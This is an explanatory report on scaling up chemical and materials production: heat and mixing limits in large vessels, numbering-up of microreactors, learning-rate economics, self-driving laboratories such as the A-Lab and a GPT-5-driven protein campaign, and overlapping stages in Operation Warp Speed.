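Many reactions give off heat. The heat comes from the whole volume of the liquid but leaves only through the surface of the vessel. *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that area grows only as volume to the power of two-thirds. A 10,000-litre vessel has 10,000 times the volume of a one-litre flask of the same shape but only about 464 times the surface. Each square centimetre therefore has to carry away about 22 times as much heat. If the flask stays 3 degrees warmer than its cooling water, the large vessel would have to be about 65 degrees warmer to lose heat fast enough. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, so the temperature may keep climbing until the reaction runs out of control.

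Mixing also slows down in larger tanks. At the same stirring power per litre, blending time in a turbulent tank grows roughly as the tank's width to the power of two-thirds. The 10,000-litre vessel is about 22 times as wide as the flask, so blending takes nearly eight times as long. The delay hardly matters for a reaction that lasts an hour, but in one that lasts a second, the ingredients react before they have spread through the tank, and by-products form wherever one of them is in excess.

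Operators can control the heat by adding the ingredients slowly. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes polymer makers doing this in large stirred tanks, which makes the cycle time long. Engineers also have to work out a suitable feeding schedule for each tank size.

Suppose a company tests a process at 10, 100 and 1,000 litres before it builds the 10,000-litre vessel, and needs two six-week rounds at each size. Copying a proven small unit would save those 36 weeks. Running more trials at once could not save them if each size reveals faults that did not appear at the previous one. Numbering-up can therefore reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence, which makes it one of the better arguments for parallel lines.

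### Many channels or many machines

The small unit is often a microreactor or millireactor, in which the ingredients flow continuously through channels from a fraction of a millimetre to a few millimetres wide. *Scale-up of micro- and milli-reactors*, by Dong, Wen and colleagues, reviews two ways to scale up by copying. Internal numbering-up feeds many channels from one pump. External numbering-up copies the complete unit, including its pump, sensors and controls. Dong and colleagues call it a daunting challenge to keep the benefits of small channels at a larger scale.

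Internal numbering-up needs less equipment, but the liquid has to divide evenly among the channels. In smooth flow through a narrow round channel, the flow rate at a given pressure is proportional to the fourth power of the width, so a channel that is 5% too narrow gets 19% less liquid, and the liquid stays in it 11% longer. If the product slowly turns into waste, a narrow channel makes too much waste and a wide one leaves ingredients unreacted, so no single pump setting suits both. In simulations of reactions like this, *Microreactor numbering-up in multi-scale networks for industrial-scale applications* shows that a more even flow can raise the share of wanted product.

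One remedy is to put a very narrow entrance in front of each channel. If the entrance resists the flow ten times as much as the channel does, the same 5% defect cuts the flow by only about 2%. The pump then has to supply 11 times the pressure, and all the entrances have to be made very precisely. *Numbered-up gas-liquid micro/milli channels reactor with modular flow distributor*, by Al-Rawashdeh, Yu and colleagues, describes a reactor for kilograms of material per hour that uses such entrances and was designed to keep differences in flow below 10%. According to the paper, microreactors for gas and liquid together mostly remain in laboratories because even distribution is complex and expensive.

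Two liquids that don't mix can be even harder to divide evenly among channels. *Numbering-up liquid-liquid systems in microfluidic reactors* reports that the split depends on the flow rate, the number of channels and the proportions of the liquids. The results varied so much between experiments that the conclusions are only qualitative, and the stable operating point shifted easily. A bundle of 100 channels can therefore behave differently from a bundle of ten, even if every channel is the same. Engineers who add channels avoid testing a larger vessel, but they may need new rounds of trials for the bundle.

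Channels can also clog. If one of ten becomes blocked and the pump maintains the total flow, the other nine each get 11% more liquid, which has 10% less time to react. In a bundle of 1,000, one blocked channel would barely change the mixture at the outlet, so finding it might take a sensor in every channel, which would use up much of the saving from sharing a pump.

With external numbering-up, operators can shut down a blocked unit while the others keep running, but they have more equipment to maintain. A hundred units with six sensors each have 600 sensors to calibrate, and if each unit needs one repair a year, technicians will make about two repairs a week. AI could monitor all the readings, but people or robots would still have to do physical work such as replacing pumps.

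A compromise is to enlarge each channel as far as heat and mixing allow, then copy it. Doubling a channel's width gives about four times the output for the same length and reaction time, but half the surface per litre. Corning, which makes glass and ceramic flow reactors, uses larger channels in its production models than in its laboratory ones.

### Seven trials in the European chemical industry

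The F³ Factory project tried to make small plants that could be copied practical for the chemical industry. From 2009 to 2013, 26 partners, including BASF, Bayer and Procter & Gamble, spent about €30 million on seven industrial case studies. They built equipment into standard containers that could plug into a shared site.

Some results support numbering-up. CORDIS reports that one polymer unit took only a few hours to unload from the delivery truck and connect. AstraZeneca got yields above 70% from continuous production of a drug ingredient, compared with 50% from batches. Bayer used the same standardised equipment for development and production, so it could transfer the process from research quickly and with little extra effort. This is the clearest example of skipping scale-up stages, although Bayer demonstrated only the first two steps of a longer synthesis in its container.

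Other processes did not fit into the small units. BASF wanted to make a polymer from two ingredients that react at very different speeds. In a tank, operators can add an ingredient gradually, but the new tubular reactor had only three points for adding more. The reactor could not make a comparable polymer, so the team switched to a simpler one. Procter & Gamble's partners developed a small reactor for detergent ingredients that worked in the laboratory, but they met obstacles in reaching the required output. The specialty chemicals company Evonik tested a foam-based catalyst that worked with gases but failed in a liquid.

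Evonik had more success with a reactor that recovers its catalyst through a membrane. The container unit ran for more than 100 hours and met its targets, but the engineers needed more time to learn how the membrane would age. A hundred copies would show how much membranes vary during their first 100 hours, but not what happens after a year.

In some large chemical plants, reactors for very hot reactions can already contain up to 30,000 copies of the same tube, but engineers usually design a new reactor for each application or capacity. According to F³ Factory's *Flexible, continuous production of chemical intermediates*, such reactions are mainly economic in plants that make more than 100,000 tonnes a year. Copying tubes has therefore not removed the need for large plants or repeated design work for these reactions.

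The project's cost estimates are encouraging but tentative. CORDIS reports a capital saving of up to 40%, but SusChem's *F3 Factory project case studies* (2013) describes this saving as potential. The chemical maker Arkema calculated that three medium-sized plants would have a 30% higher net profit value than one large plant. Capital and labour would cost more per tonne, but the company would save on transport and could add plants as demand grew. Rhodia-Solvay, another partner, thought it could cut investment by 30% to 50%, but only with drastically simpler equipment.

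### The price of copies

The usual argument for a large plant is the six-tenths rule, under which a plant's cost grows as its capacity to the power of 0.6. According to *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023), Haldi and Whitcombe derived such a relationship from industry data, with a power often close to 0.6. A worked example in Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* gives 0.64. Part of the reason is geometry, because a larger tank has less steel wall to pay for per unit of volume.

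By this rule, a plant with ten times the capacity costs about four times as much, while ten copies of the small plant cost ten times as much if copying brings no savings. Learning narrows the gap. If each doubling of the number built lowers the cost of the next unit by a learning rate R, unit number n costs

n^(−b) times as much as the first, where b = −log₂(1 − R)

The total cost of N units grows roughly as N^(1 − b). To match the six-tenths rule, b has to be 0.4, which means a learning rate of about 24%.

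| Increase in capacity | One larger plant | Copies, no learning | Copies, 10% learning | Copies, 20% learning | Copies, 24% learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 100 times | 16 | 100 | 58 | 33 | 26 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 1,000 | 412 | 159 | 106 |

The figures are multiples of the cost of the first small unit. Even at 24%, the small units together cost up to two-thirds more than one large plant, because the early ones are expensive. The two totals would match if the 24% applied to the average cost of all units built so far, as in Wright's hypothesis about aircraft.

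In *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, Weber and Snowden-Swan give learning rates of no more than about 10% for building chemical plants on site. They also cite a survey of more than 40 chemical processes, in which the average rate was about 20%, counting operating experience as well as construction.

Weber and Snowden-Swan apply both learning rates to a proposed small plant that turns sewage sludge and manure into oil. The first plant would cost about $1.66 million and make ten barrels a day. The 1,500th would cost about $550,000 with 10% learning and $160,000 with 20%. Even with 20% learning, all 1,500 would cost about $350 million in total, while the six-tenths rule gives roughly $130 million for a single plant of the same total capacity. Small plants may still be the better choice because farms and sewage works are scattered and wet waste is expensive to move.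 Weber and Snowden-Swan call their equipment costs highly uncertain, partly because they scaled them down so far from larger plants.

A company in a hurry may also benefit less from learning. The hundredth unit is cheap because its makers have already built 99. If the company orders all hundred at once from several workshops, the workshops will learn most of the lessons too late to lower the price.

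### Do small technologies learn faster?

Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, argue that mass-producing small units generally saves as much as building larger ones. They say that large power plants have lower running costs mainly because they need less labour, so cheap automation could remove the advantage. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) summarises evidence that, in four electricity technologies, unit size had no significant effect on operating costs excluding labour. If AI and robots could run a plant without staff, one of the main objections to hundreds of small plants would be much weaker.

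*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) found that, across 41 technologies from home appliances to hydroelectric dams, the learning rate was on average 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size. It was above 17% for units smaller than 10 kilowatts and below 11% for units larger than 100 megawatts. Small units go through more generations in a given time, so improvements can enter production sooner and makers can scrap bad designs more easily.

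That trend is too shallow to settle the argument about cost, because it would reach the 24% learning rate needed to match the six-tenths rule only for units of less than one watt. Some technologies do much better than the trend, including lithium-ion batteries for electronic devices, at 30%. Unit size explains only 22% of the variation in learning rates, so it is a poor predictor of how fast a particular new process will improve.

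*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared technologies on a wider range of measures. It calls small, cheap, repeatable technologies "granular" and large, indivisible ones "lumpy". Granular technologies spread faster and had shorter lifetimes and higher learning rates, though unit size explained only a third of the variation in learning rates.

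Ordinary learning curves usually measure experience by total capacity, so they can count savings from larger units as learning. If each new power plant is twice as large as the last and its cost follows the six-tenths rule, the cost per megawatt falls by 24% each time, and the curve shows a 24% learning rate even if nobody has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues therefore removed the savings from larger units and measured experience by the number of units built. Smaller technologies still had higher learning rates. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* makes a similar separation and shows that economies of scale produced a substantial share of the fall in cost for several technologies.

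Selection is a more serious problem. A reliable learning curve needs several doublings of production, so small technologies that failed early are mostly missing from these comparisons. The technologies also differ in more than size. An air conditioner and a hydroelectric dam have different customers, lifetimes and amounts of on-site work. Sweerts and colleagues warn that published learning rates rest on different methods, and that the comparison may not be valid across different kinds of technology. According to the energy podcast Volts, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt offer another explanation for the differences, based on how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each customer. If they are right, making a complicated plant smaller would not help much unless it also became simpler or more standard.

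Small units may also depend on large factories to keep their costs low. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger factories account for over a third of the fall in solar panel costs from 2001 to 2012. A company that added more small factories instead of building bigger ones would have given up some of that saving.

The history of energy technologies suggests starting with small units and building larger ones later. *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2012) found that unit sizes grew only after an often long period of experiments with many small units. Hundreds of pilot lines could shorten that period by running many of the experiments at the same time. They could also supply the first customers while engineers designed a larger plant, so customers would not have to wait for the product, although the larger plant's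 savings would come later.

### From vaccine mixers to electrolysers

Makers of mRNA vaccines had a mixing problem well suited to numbering-up. They enclose the mRNA, the vaccine's genetic instructions, in fatty particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. To do this, they combine a jet of mRNA in water with a jet of fats, called lipids, in ethanol. The water dilutes the ethanol, and the lipids come out of solution and close around the mRNA in a fraction of a second. If the jets mix too slowly, the particles are larger and less uniform.

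To make vaccine for the world in 2020 and 2021, Pfizer's engineers ran many coin-sized jet mixers in parallel instead of designing a large one. This meant they did not have to prove that a bigger mixer worked, at a time when programmes such as Operation Warp Speed were paying for doses before the clinical results were in. The extra mixers did not shorten the sterile filling or quality tests that followed, so Pfizer had to speed up those steps separately.

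In a furnace, by contrast, the aim is usually to keep heat in. A furnace one-tenth as wide has ten times as much surface for each litre inside, so it loses more heat for every tonne it processes. Wilson and colleagues found no granular substitutes for steel and cement manufacturing among the examples they reviewed. Small nuclear reactors are also at a disadvantage, according to a 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, because some of their costs do not shrink in proportion to their power. Factory-built modules do not remove this disadvantage, and large reactors can use such modules too.

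In processes that handle solids, powders and slurries tend to block narrow channels. Handling solids also lowered the expected learning rate by 6.5 percentage points in the survey that Weber and Snowden-Swan cite.

Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, are easier to divide into small units. Their output depends on electrode area, so a larger plant needs more of it in any arrangement. Manufacturers already assemble many identical cells into a stack and install many stacks side by side. The transformers, gas separators and compressors are still cheaper per tonne of hydrogen when they are large. It therefore makes sense to add more stacks but share the other equipment, although a fault in that equipment can then stop many stacks at once.

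Sinopec's plant at Kuqa in western China, which opened in 2023, has 52 electrolysers of about five megawatts each. It ran well below capacity at first, partly because the electrolysers could not operate safely at power levels as low as their makers had advertised. With 52 units, operators can respond to a fall in solar power by switching some off and running the rest at a higher load, which they could not do with a single large electrolyser. But every unit of the same design has the same lower limit. Testing one unit on unsteady power for a season might have revealed the problem before Sinopec installed the other 51, but it would have delayed the plant by a season.

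## What automated laboratories have shown

The closest thing today to an AI-directed pilot line is a self-driving laboratory. Software chooses a recipe, robots make a sample, instruments measure it, and the software updates its model of how recipes affect results before choosing the next recipe. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and X-ray the product. An algorithm then checks whether the product is the intended compound and changes the recipe if it isn't.

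The software often chooses by Bayesian optimisation, which favours recipes that look good or whose results are hard to predict. The textbook version assumes that every trial produces a number. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) lists several ways in which real laboratories differ from this, including failed syntheses, late measurements and equipment that drifts. If a film peels off its glass before it is measured and the software ignores the trial, those settings stay unexplored in its model, and it may keep sending the robots back to them. Drift makes recipes from different months hard to compare, because a furnace that has become slightly hotter can make a later recipe look better than it is. Running the trials together reduces this problem, which is a small advantage of large batches.

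### Fewer experiments, but not always less time

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much better these methods are than simpler ways of choosing experiments. They use two measures:

acceleration factor = experiments the simpler method needs ÷ experiments the software needs, to reach the same result

enhancement factor = the software's best result ÷ the simpler method's best result, after the same number of experiments

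Suppose the software reaches a yield of 60% after 20 experiments, while random choice reaches 40% after 20 and needs 120 to reach 60%. The acceleration factor is then 6 (120/20), and the enhancement factor is 1.5 (60%/40%).

Across 42 studies with 63 comparisons, the median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust. The enhancement factor usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, so a search with six settings would gain most after 60 to 120 experiments. After that, the simpler method catches up because it eventually tries good recipes too. The peak ranged from 1.1 to 23, largely because some materials leave more room for improvement than others. If a typical recipe already gives 80% of the best possible result, no method can have an enhancement factor above 1.25.

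Most of these comparisons are with random choice, a low standard for a factory with experienced engineers. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the software took ten. In another, 50 chemists did better than the software over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

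The speedup also depends on how good a recipe has to be. Liu, Rolston and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Knowledge Constraints for Process Optimization*, simulated a search for better solar cells and compared their software with the common practice of changing one setting at a time. The software needed less than a fifth as many trials to reach 80% of the best possible efficiency, and about half as many to reach 90%. After about 120 trials, the one-at-a-time method did better. Adesiji and colleagues list an acceleration factor of 61 for the same study because they compare the software with recipes spread evenly over the range of settings.

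The typical figure of 6 may also be too high. Only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues found included any comparison, and a laboratory with a disappointing result has less reason to publish a comparison. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors in their table come from physical experiments run for both methods. The rest come from old data or computer models.

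Even a reliable acceleration factor measures a reduction in trials, which may not save any time. A random search can run in a single round, because none of its trials depends on an earlier result. If one recipe in 1,000 is good enough, a random search needs 693 trials for an even chance of finding one (0.999 to the power of 693 is about a half). Software with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 116 trials, or six rounds of 20. With a six-week cycle and 700 pilot lines, the random search would take six weeks and the software 36. With only 20 lines, the random search would need 35 rounds, or about four years. The software therefore saves the most time when lines are scarce. A company with 700 lines would do better to combine the two methods, running a large first round and then using the software to choose the trials for a second.

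### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets during 17 days of independent operation. It ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024), which works out to roughly six per target over the 17 days. The team made two more compounds with some human help.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised doubts about the analysis, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined him in a fuller check. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they praised the robots and the recipe planning but concluded that none of the compounds was new.

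The dispute is mainly about how to interpret X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. A powdered crystal therefore produces a pattern of peaks, whose angles depend on the spacing of the layers and whose heights depend on which atoms are where. To identify a compound, researchers use Rietveld refinement, in which software calculates the pattern for a proposed structure and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

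A close match can still be wrong, because different structures can have almost the same pattern. Many of the A-Lab's targets contained two metals that could occupy the same kind of position in the crystal. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two are mixed at random. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures that contains no crystals with this kind of disorder, so a predicted compound could count as new even if chemists had known the disordered version for decades.

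One of the A-Lab's targets was an ordered oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Its X-ray pattern should have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the sample's pattern lacked it. The spacing between the sample's atoms was about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made this well-known mixture instead.

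In other cases, X-rays could hardly have identified the compound. How strongly an atom scatters X-rays depends on its number of electrons. Neutral tin atoms have 50 and antimony atoms have 51, so swapping them barely changes the X-ray pattern. One of the A-Lab's tin and antimony compounds was probably a disordered material that chemists had already described in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues checked 36 successes claimed by the A-Lab team for four kinds of error and found at least one in 35 of them. In 24, there was no evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms. In 18, the calculated pattern matched the measurements too poorly to be reliable. In eight, the A-Lab team had analysed the sample using a different structure from the predicted one. Three compounds were already in the database of known crystals. Leeman and colleagues also objected that the A-Lab team counted a sample as a success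 if the target made up more than half of its weight, whereas chemists normally try to make a new material nearly pure.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, published additional data in reply. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His team later corrected the *Nature* paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake.

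The different counts appear to fit together as follows:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 58 | All the targets |
| 43 | 36 full successes and 7 partial ones, in which the target was less than half of the sample |
| 41 | The 43, without two that needed human help |
| 40 | The 41, without the compound in the training data |
| 36 | The 40, without the four inconclusive cases |

The 36 compounds that Szymanski and colleagues confirmed are therefore a different set from the 36 full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined. The set the critics examined includes the two compounds made with human help and excludes the seven partial successes.

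The critics were right about novelty, as the researchers largely concede in their correction. The correction is probably the better guide to what the samples contained, because the researchers had the original measurements and outside reviewers checked their new analysis, while the critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But the researchers were also defending their own work, and experts still could not settle four of the 40 cases from X-rays alone. Correct identification matters more to a factory than novelty, because engineers can use a material that somebody else discovered but not one that the software has misidentified.

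### Why more trials produce more mistakes

Suppose a test passes every good recipe and 2% of bad ones. A company with few lines might test only its 20 most promising recipes, of which ten are good. All ten pass, and there is only about a one-in-five chance that at least one bad recipe also passes. A company with hundreds of lines can also test less promising recipes. If it tests 1,000 and only 15 are good, about 20 bad recipes will pass too, so more than half of the recipes that pass will be bad.

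Choosing the recipe with the best result also tends to overstate how good it is. If 100 recipes are equally good and each measurement is typically off by one percentage point, the highest result will be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.2 points with 1,000 recipes. If engineers move the top-scoring recipe straight to a factory, it will probably do worse there, even if the factory copies the pilot line perfectly.

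Repeating the promising trials removes most of these errors. If the company tests its 35 apparent successes again, on average fewer than one of the 20 bad recipes should pass a second time. This takes only 35 trials, but it adds another round and works only if the errors are random. The A-Lab's software did not allow for disorder, so repeating an experiment would probably have produced the same wrong answer. The company would need a different kind of measurement, or different software, to find such an error.

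In a closed loop, a misread result also affects later trials. The software then either stops work on a target it hasn't made or keeps changing a recipe that already works.

Experts can check the results, but if each X-ray pattern takes an hour, a laboratory running 21 experiments a day would need two or three full-time experts, and a hundred such laboratories would need about 260. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues thought that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable and called for better AI tools to do it. Such tools might be more useful than additional robots, because robots already produce samples faster than people can check them.

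### How long a round takes

Hastings, Mulukutla and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Multi-Objective Alloy Discovery through Efficient Bayesian Methods*, searched for strong, hard alloys of up to six metals. Varying each metal in steps of 5% gave about 53,000 possible alloys, and calculations ruled out all but 2,437. The team made and tested 80 of them in five rounds of 16. For each alloy, they melted a 30-gram ingot, turned it over and remelted it seven times, baked it for a day, forged it and cut it into test pieces. Software used the earlier results to choose the alloys for each new round, and every round improved the range of available trade-offs between the alloys' properties.

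To see how much the batches helped, Hastings and colleagues simulated a similar search with 20 alloys per round. They assumed that a round of 20 takes six weeks and a single test takes two, so 80 alloys would take 24 weeks in batches and about three years one at a time. The batch search also found good alloys more reliably, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the batch search used many models of the data at once.

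The batch of 20 alloys probably takes three times as long as a single test because the alloys have to share furnaces and testing machines. With 20 complete sets of equipment, each round could take two weeks, so five rounds would take ten weeks instead of 30.

Liu and colleagues faced a similar limit when they made real solar cells from perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that they sprayed onto glass and hardened with a jet of plasma. They tested five rounds of 20 recipes, varying six settings, including temperature and spraying speed. They chose 20 because the thermal evaporator that adds the upper layers holds up to 20 pieces of glass and takes three and a half hours however many are inside.

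By their estimates for the main steps, one recipe takes about six hours from cleaning the glass to measuring the cell, and 20 recipes take about 13 hours. A twenty-first needs a second load in the evaporator, so 21 recipes take about 18 hours. Filling the evaporator therefore gives 20 times as many results in about twice the time. Twenty complete sets of equipment, each making one cell, would finish all 20 in about six hours.

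The campaign reached 18.5% efficiency, the best the team had achieved with this method. But one of the 20 recipes in the first round, which the team chose before seeing any results, had already reached 17.7%. The next three rounds produced nothing better, and the final improvement came only when the team narrowed its search to settings near the predicted best. The later rounds were more useful for finding recipes that worked well. Ten of the 85 recipes that passed a visual check gave more than 17%, compared with one of 50 in a separate set spread evenly over the settings. Several good recipes close together are valuable to a factory because its settings are never perfectly steady.

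*Self-Driving Lab Speeds Up Materials Development* (Bauer, 2026), a press release from Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, makes speed its main claim. But the number of experiments per day does not measure how often a laboratory can learn from its results. For example, a laboratory that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours could learn from its results 120 times if it ran them one after another, at six minutes each, but only once if it started them all together and got every result at the end.

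The largest of these campaigns connected OpenAI's GPT-5 language model to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Its goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments and interpreted the data. Machines mixed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the glow of a fluorescent test protein. R&D World reports that the campaign ran 36,000 experiments over six months, and Blotnick's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* reports that it took six rounds.

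*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier result, and that each litre of mixture produced 27% more protein. Together, these figures imply that the mixture became about 24% cheaper per litre. They don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices and how much from running 36,000 trials.

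OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories can remove it. The campaign it describes averaged a month per round. Cell-free reactions usually take hours, so most of the month was probably spent preparing materials, setting up the machines and improving the system. If so, future campaigns could be much faster without running more trials at once.

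| Campaign | Trials | Rounds | Trials per round | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloys | 80 | 5 | 16 | About 30 weeks, at six weeks per round |
| Solar cells | 100 | 5 | 20 | About 66 hours for the main steps |
| Cell-free protein | 36,000 | 6 | 6,000 on average | 6 months |

All three campaigns had five or six rounds, although the protein campaign ran hundreds of times as many trials per round. The number of rounds may not reflect what the problems required, because Liu and colleagues had limited themselves to 100 recipes, and Hastings and colleagues chose a number of rounds that would fit into about a year. None of the teams tested whether two much larger rounds would have done as well, which is what a company with hundreds of pilot lines would most like to know.

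### Robots that need rescuing

The A-Lab has run for about three years, and Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that it works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It still stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and its robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to solve the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could switch it on.

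One laboratory can manage like this, but a hundred would need far more help. If each one stopped one night a week, someone would have to deal with about 14 stoppages a night. AI could probably take over some of the work that students do through the cameras, but a person or a more capable robot would still have to clean up spills.

Processes with more steps are more likely to be interrupted. An A-Lab experiment has a handful of main steps, while a chip goes through hundreds. If each step runs without trouble 99.9% of the time, a 500-step process finishes without a stoppage only about 61% of the time. Chip factories are already highly automated, but they run established processes on equipment that engineers have refined for years. A pilot line for a new process would probably stop more often, and a stoppage between two steps can spoil the sample as well as delay it.

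### From a good sample to a product

The A-Lab's X-ray test can show that a powder contains the intended compound. It can't show whether the compound is useful, whether a factory could make it pure, or how much it would cost, all of which a manufacturer needs to know.

Hastings and colleagues measured their alloys' strength, hardness and response to different speeds of loading. A company making engine parts would also need to know how the metal resists fatigue and corrosion, and whether it can be welded. These tests could run side by side, but some take months. The 30-gram ingots were only about four centimetres long. A large casting cools more slowly, giving unwanted crystals more time to form, so engineers would have to retest the alloy at full size.

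The solar cells were much further from being a product. Each had an area of 0.21 square centimetres, and a panel of one square metre is nearly 50,000 times as large. If the film has one pinhole for every 20 square centimetres, 99% of the small cells would have none, but the panel would have about 500. The software also learned from the best of several cells made with each recipe. Manufacturers care more about the worst cell, because a panel connects many cells and a weak one can reduce the output of the others.

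Liu and colleagues also optimised only the perovskite layer. They applied another layer by spin coating, in which a spinning plate spreads the liquid. They say spin coating perovskite is unsuitable for a production line. If a factory replaced the spin-coating step for the other layer, the best perovskite settings might change too. Liu and colleagues estimate that reaching a steady process for full-size panels usually takes months to years.

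The protein campaign led to a product much sooner. Ginkgo Bioworks was already selling the improved mixture when it announced the results. There was little left to develop, because the experiments had optimised the mixture itself and laboratory customers need only small amounts. The trials used one standard test protein, however, so customers who want a different protein may need to adjust the mixture.

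Developers of solar panels and alloys can use the same software for their larger trials, where it may be more valuable. A trial with a full-size panel uses thousands of times as much material as one with a small cell and occupies a much larger machine. A company is unlikely to have hundreds of such machines, so running fewer trials would also mean less time waiting for equipment.

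## Crash programmes that overlapped their stages

A company can also save time by overlapping the stages of a project, at the risk of wasted work. For example, a company that orders machines for the full-scale factory while engineers are still running trials on the pilot line may buy the wrong ones. Two government programmes took this risk on a very large scale: Operation Warp Speed, which backed Covid-19 vaccines in the United States, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

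### Six vaccines on three platforms

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. That August, Moncef Slaoui (the programme's chief adviser) and Hepburn described its strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). They wanted tens of millions of doses from the end of the year and up to 300 million by mid-2021. To improve the odds, they planned to back eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms (general ways of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease).

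The programme ended up with six vaccines on three platforms. All six train the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making the spike. Viral-vector vaccines carry the instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike itself. The table combines two 2021 reports by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes: *Operation Warp Speed* and *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation*.

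| Developer | Platform | Production contract for 100 million doses | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | First results from its large trials |
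| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Large US trial under way |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Medium-sized trial under way |

Nobody could tell beforehand which platform would be fastest. *Vaccines for COVID-19*, a 2020 review, suggested that older methods might overtake newer ones such as mRNA once companies scaled up production. But according to GAO, the first three authorised vaccines used the mRNA and viral-vector platforms, which no licensed vaccine had used before. If the government had backed only the proven protein platform, it would have had no vaccine in March 2021.

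Using several platforms did not protect the programme from the risk that the spike, which all six vaccines targeted, was the wrong target. Suppose that risk was 20%, and that each vaccine had a 50% chance of working if the spike was the right target. Six vaccines would then give a 79% chance of at least one success, and 60 would give 80%.

### The price of not waiting

Between March and November 2020, the US government awarded about $12.8 billion to develop the vaccines and buy the first 600 million doses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet authorised any of the vaccines, so much of the money paid for at-risk manufacturing, which means making doses before knowing whether they will be approved for use.

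Five of the companies received payments as they reached agreed milestones, whether or not their vaccine had authorisation. Pfizer took the risk itself, since the government would pay it $19.50 a dose only after authorisation and delivery. Moderna, which received milestone payments and separate development money, charged $12.25 a dose plus $3 if it got authorisation by the end of January 2021. The difference suggests that a company charges more when it carries the risk of failure, although two contracts are too few to estimate how much more. Pfizer's success also shows that a government can get early capacity by promising to buy the product, without paying for the factory in advance.

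In late March 2021, $4.6 billion of the $8.75 billion in contracts in the table was for vaccines the FDA had not authorised. The government could limit its losses by ending a contract and paying only for part of the work. Even so, an ordinary company would find it hard to justify spending more than half its budget on unauthorised products.

The economic case for doing so is that a month of a pandemic costs far more than an idle factory. Suppose that early manufacturing costs $2 billion per vaccine, that each vaccine independently has a 20% chance of success, and that early manufacturing brings the first doses forward by six months. Five vaccines give a 67.2% chance of at least one success and six give 73.8%, so the sixth adds about 6.55 percentage points. It is worth paying for if a month's delay costs more than

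$2 billion ÷ (0.0655 × 6) ≈ $5.1 billion

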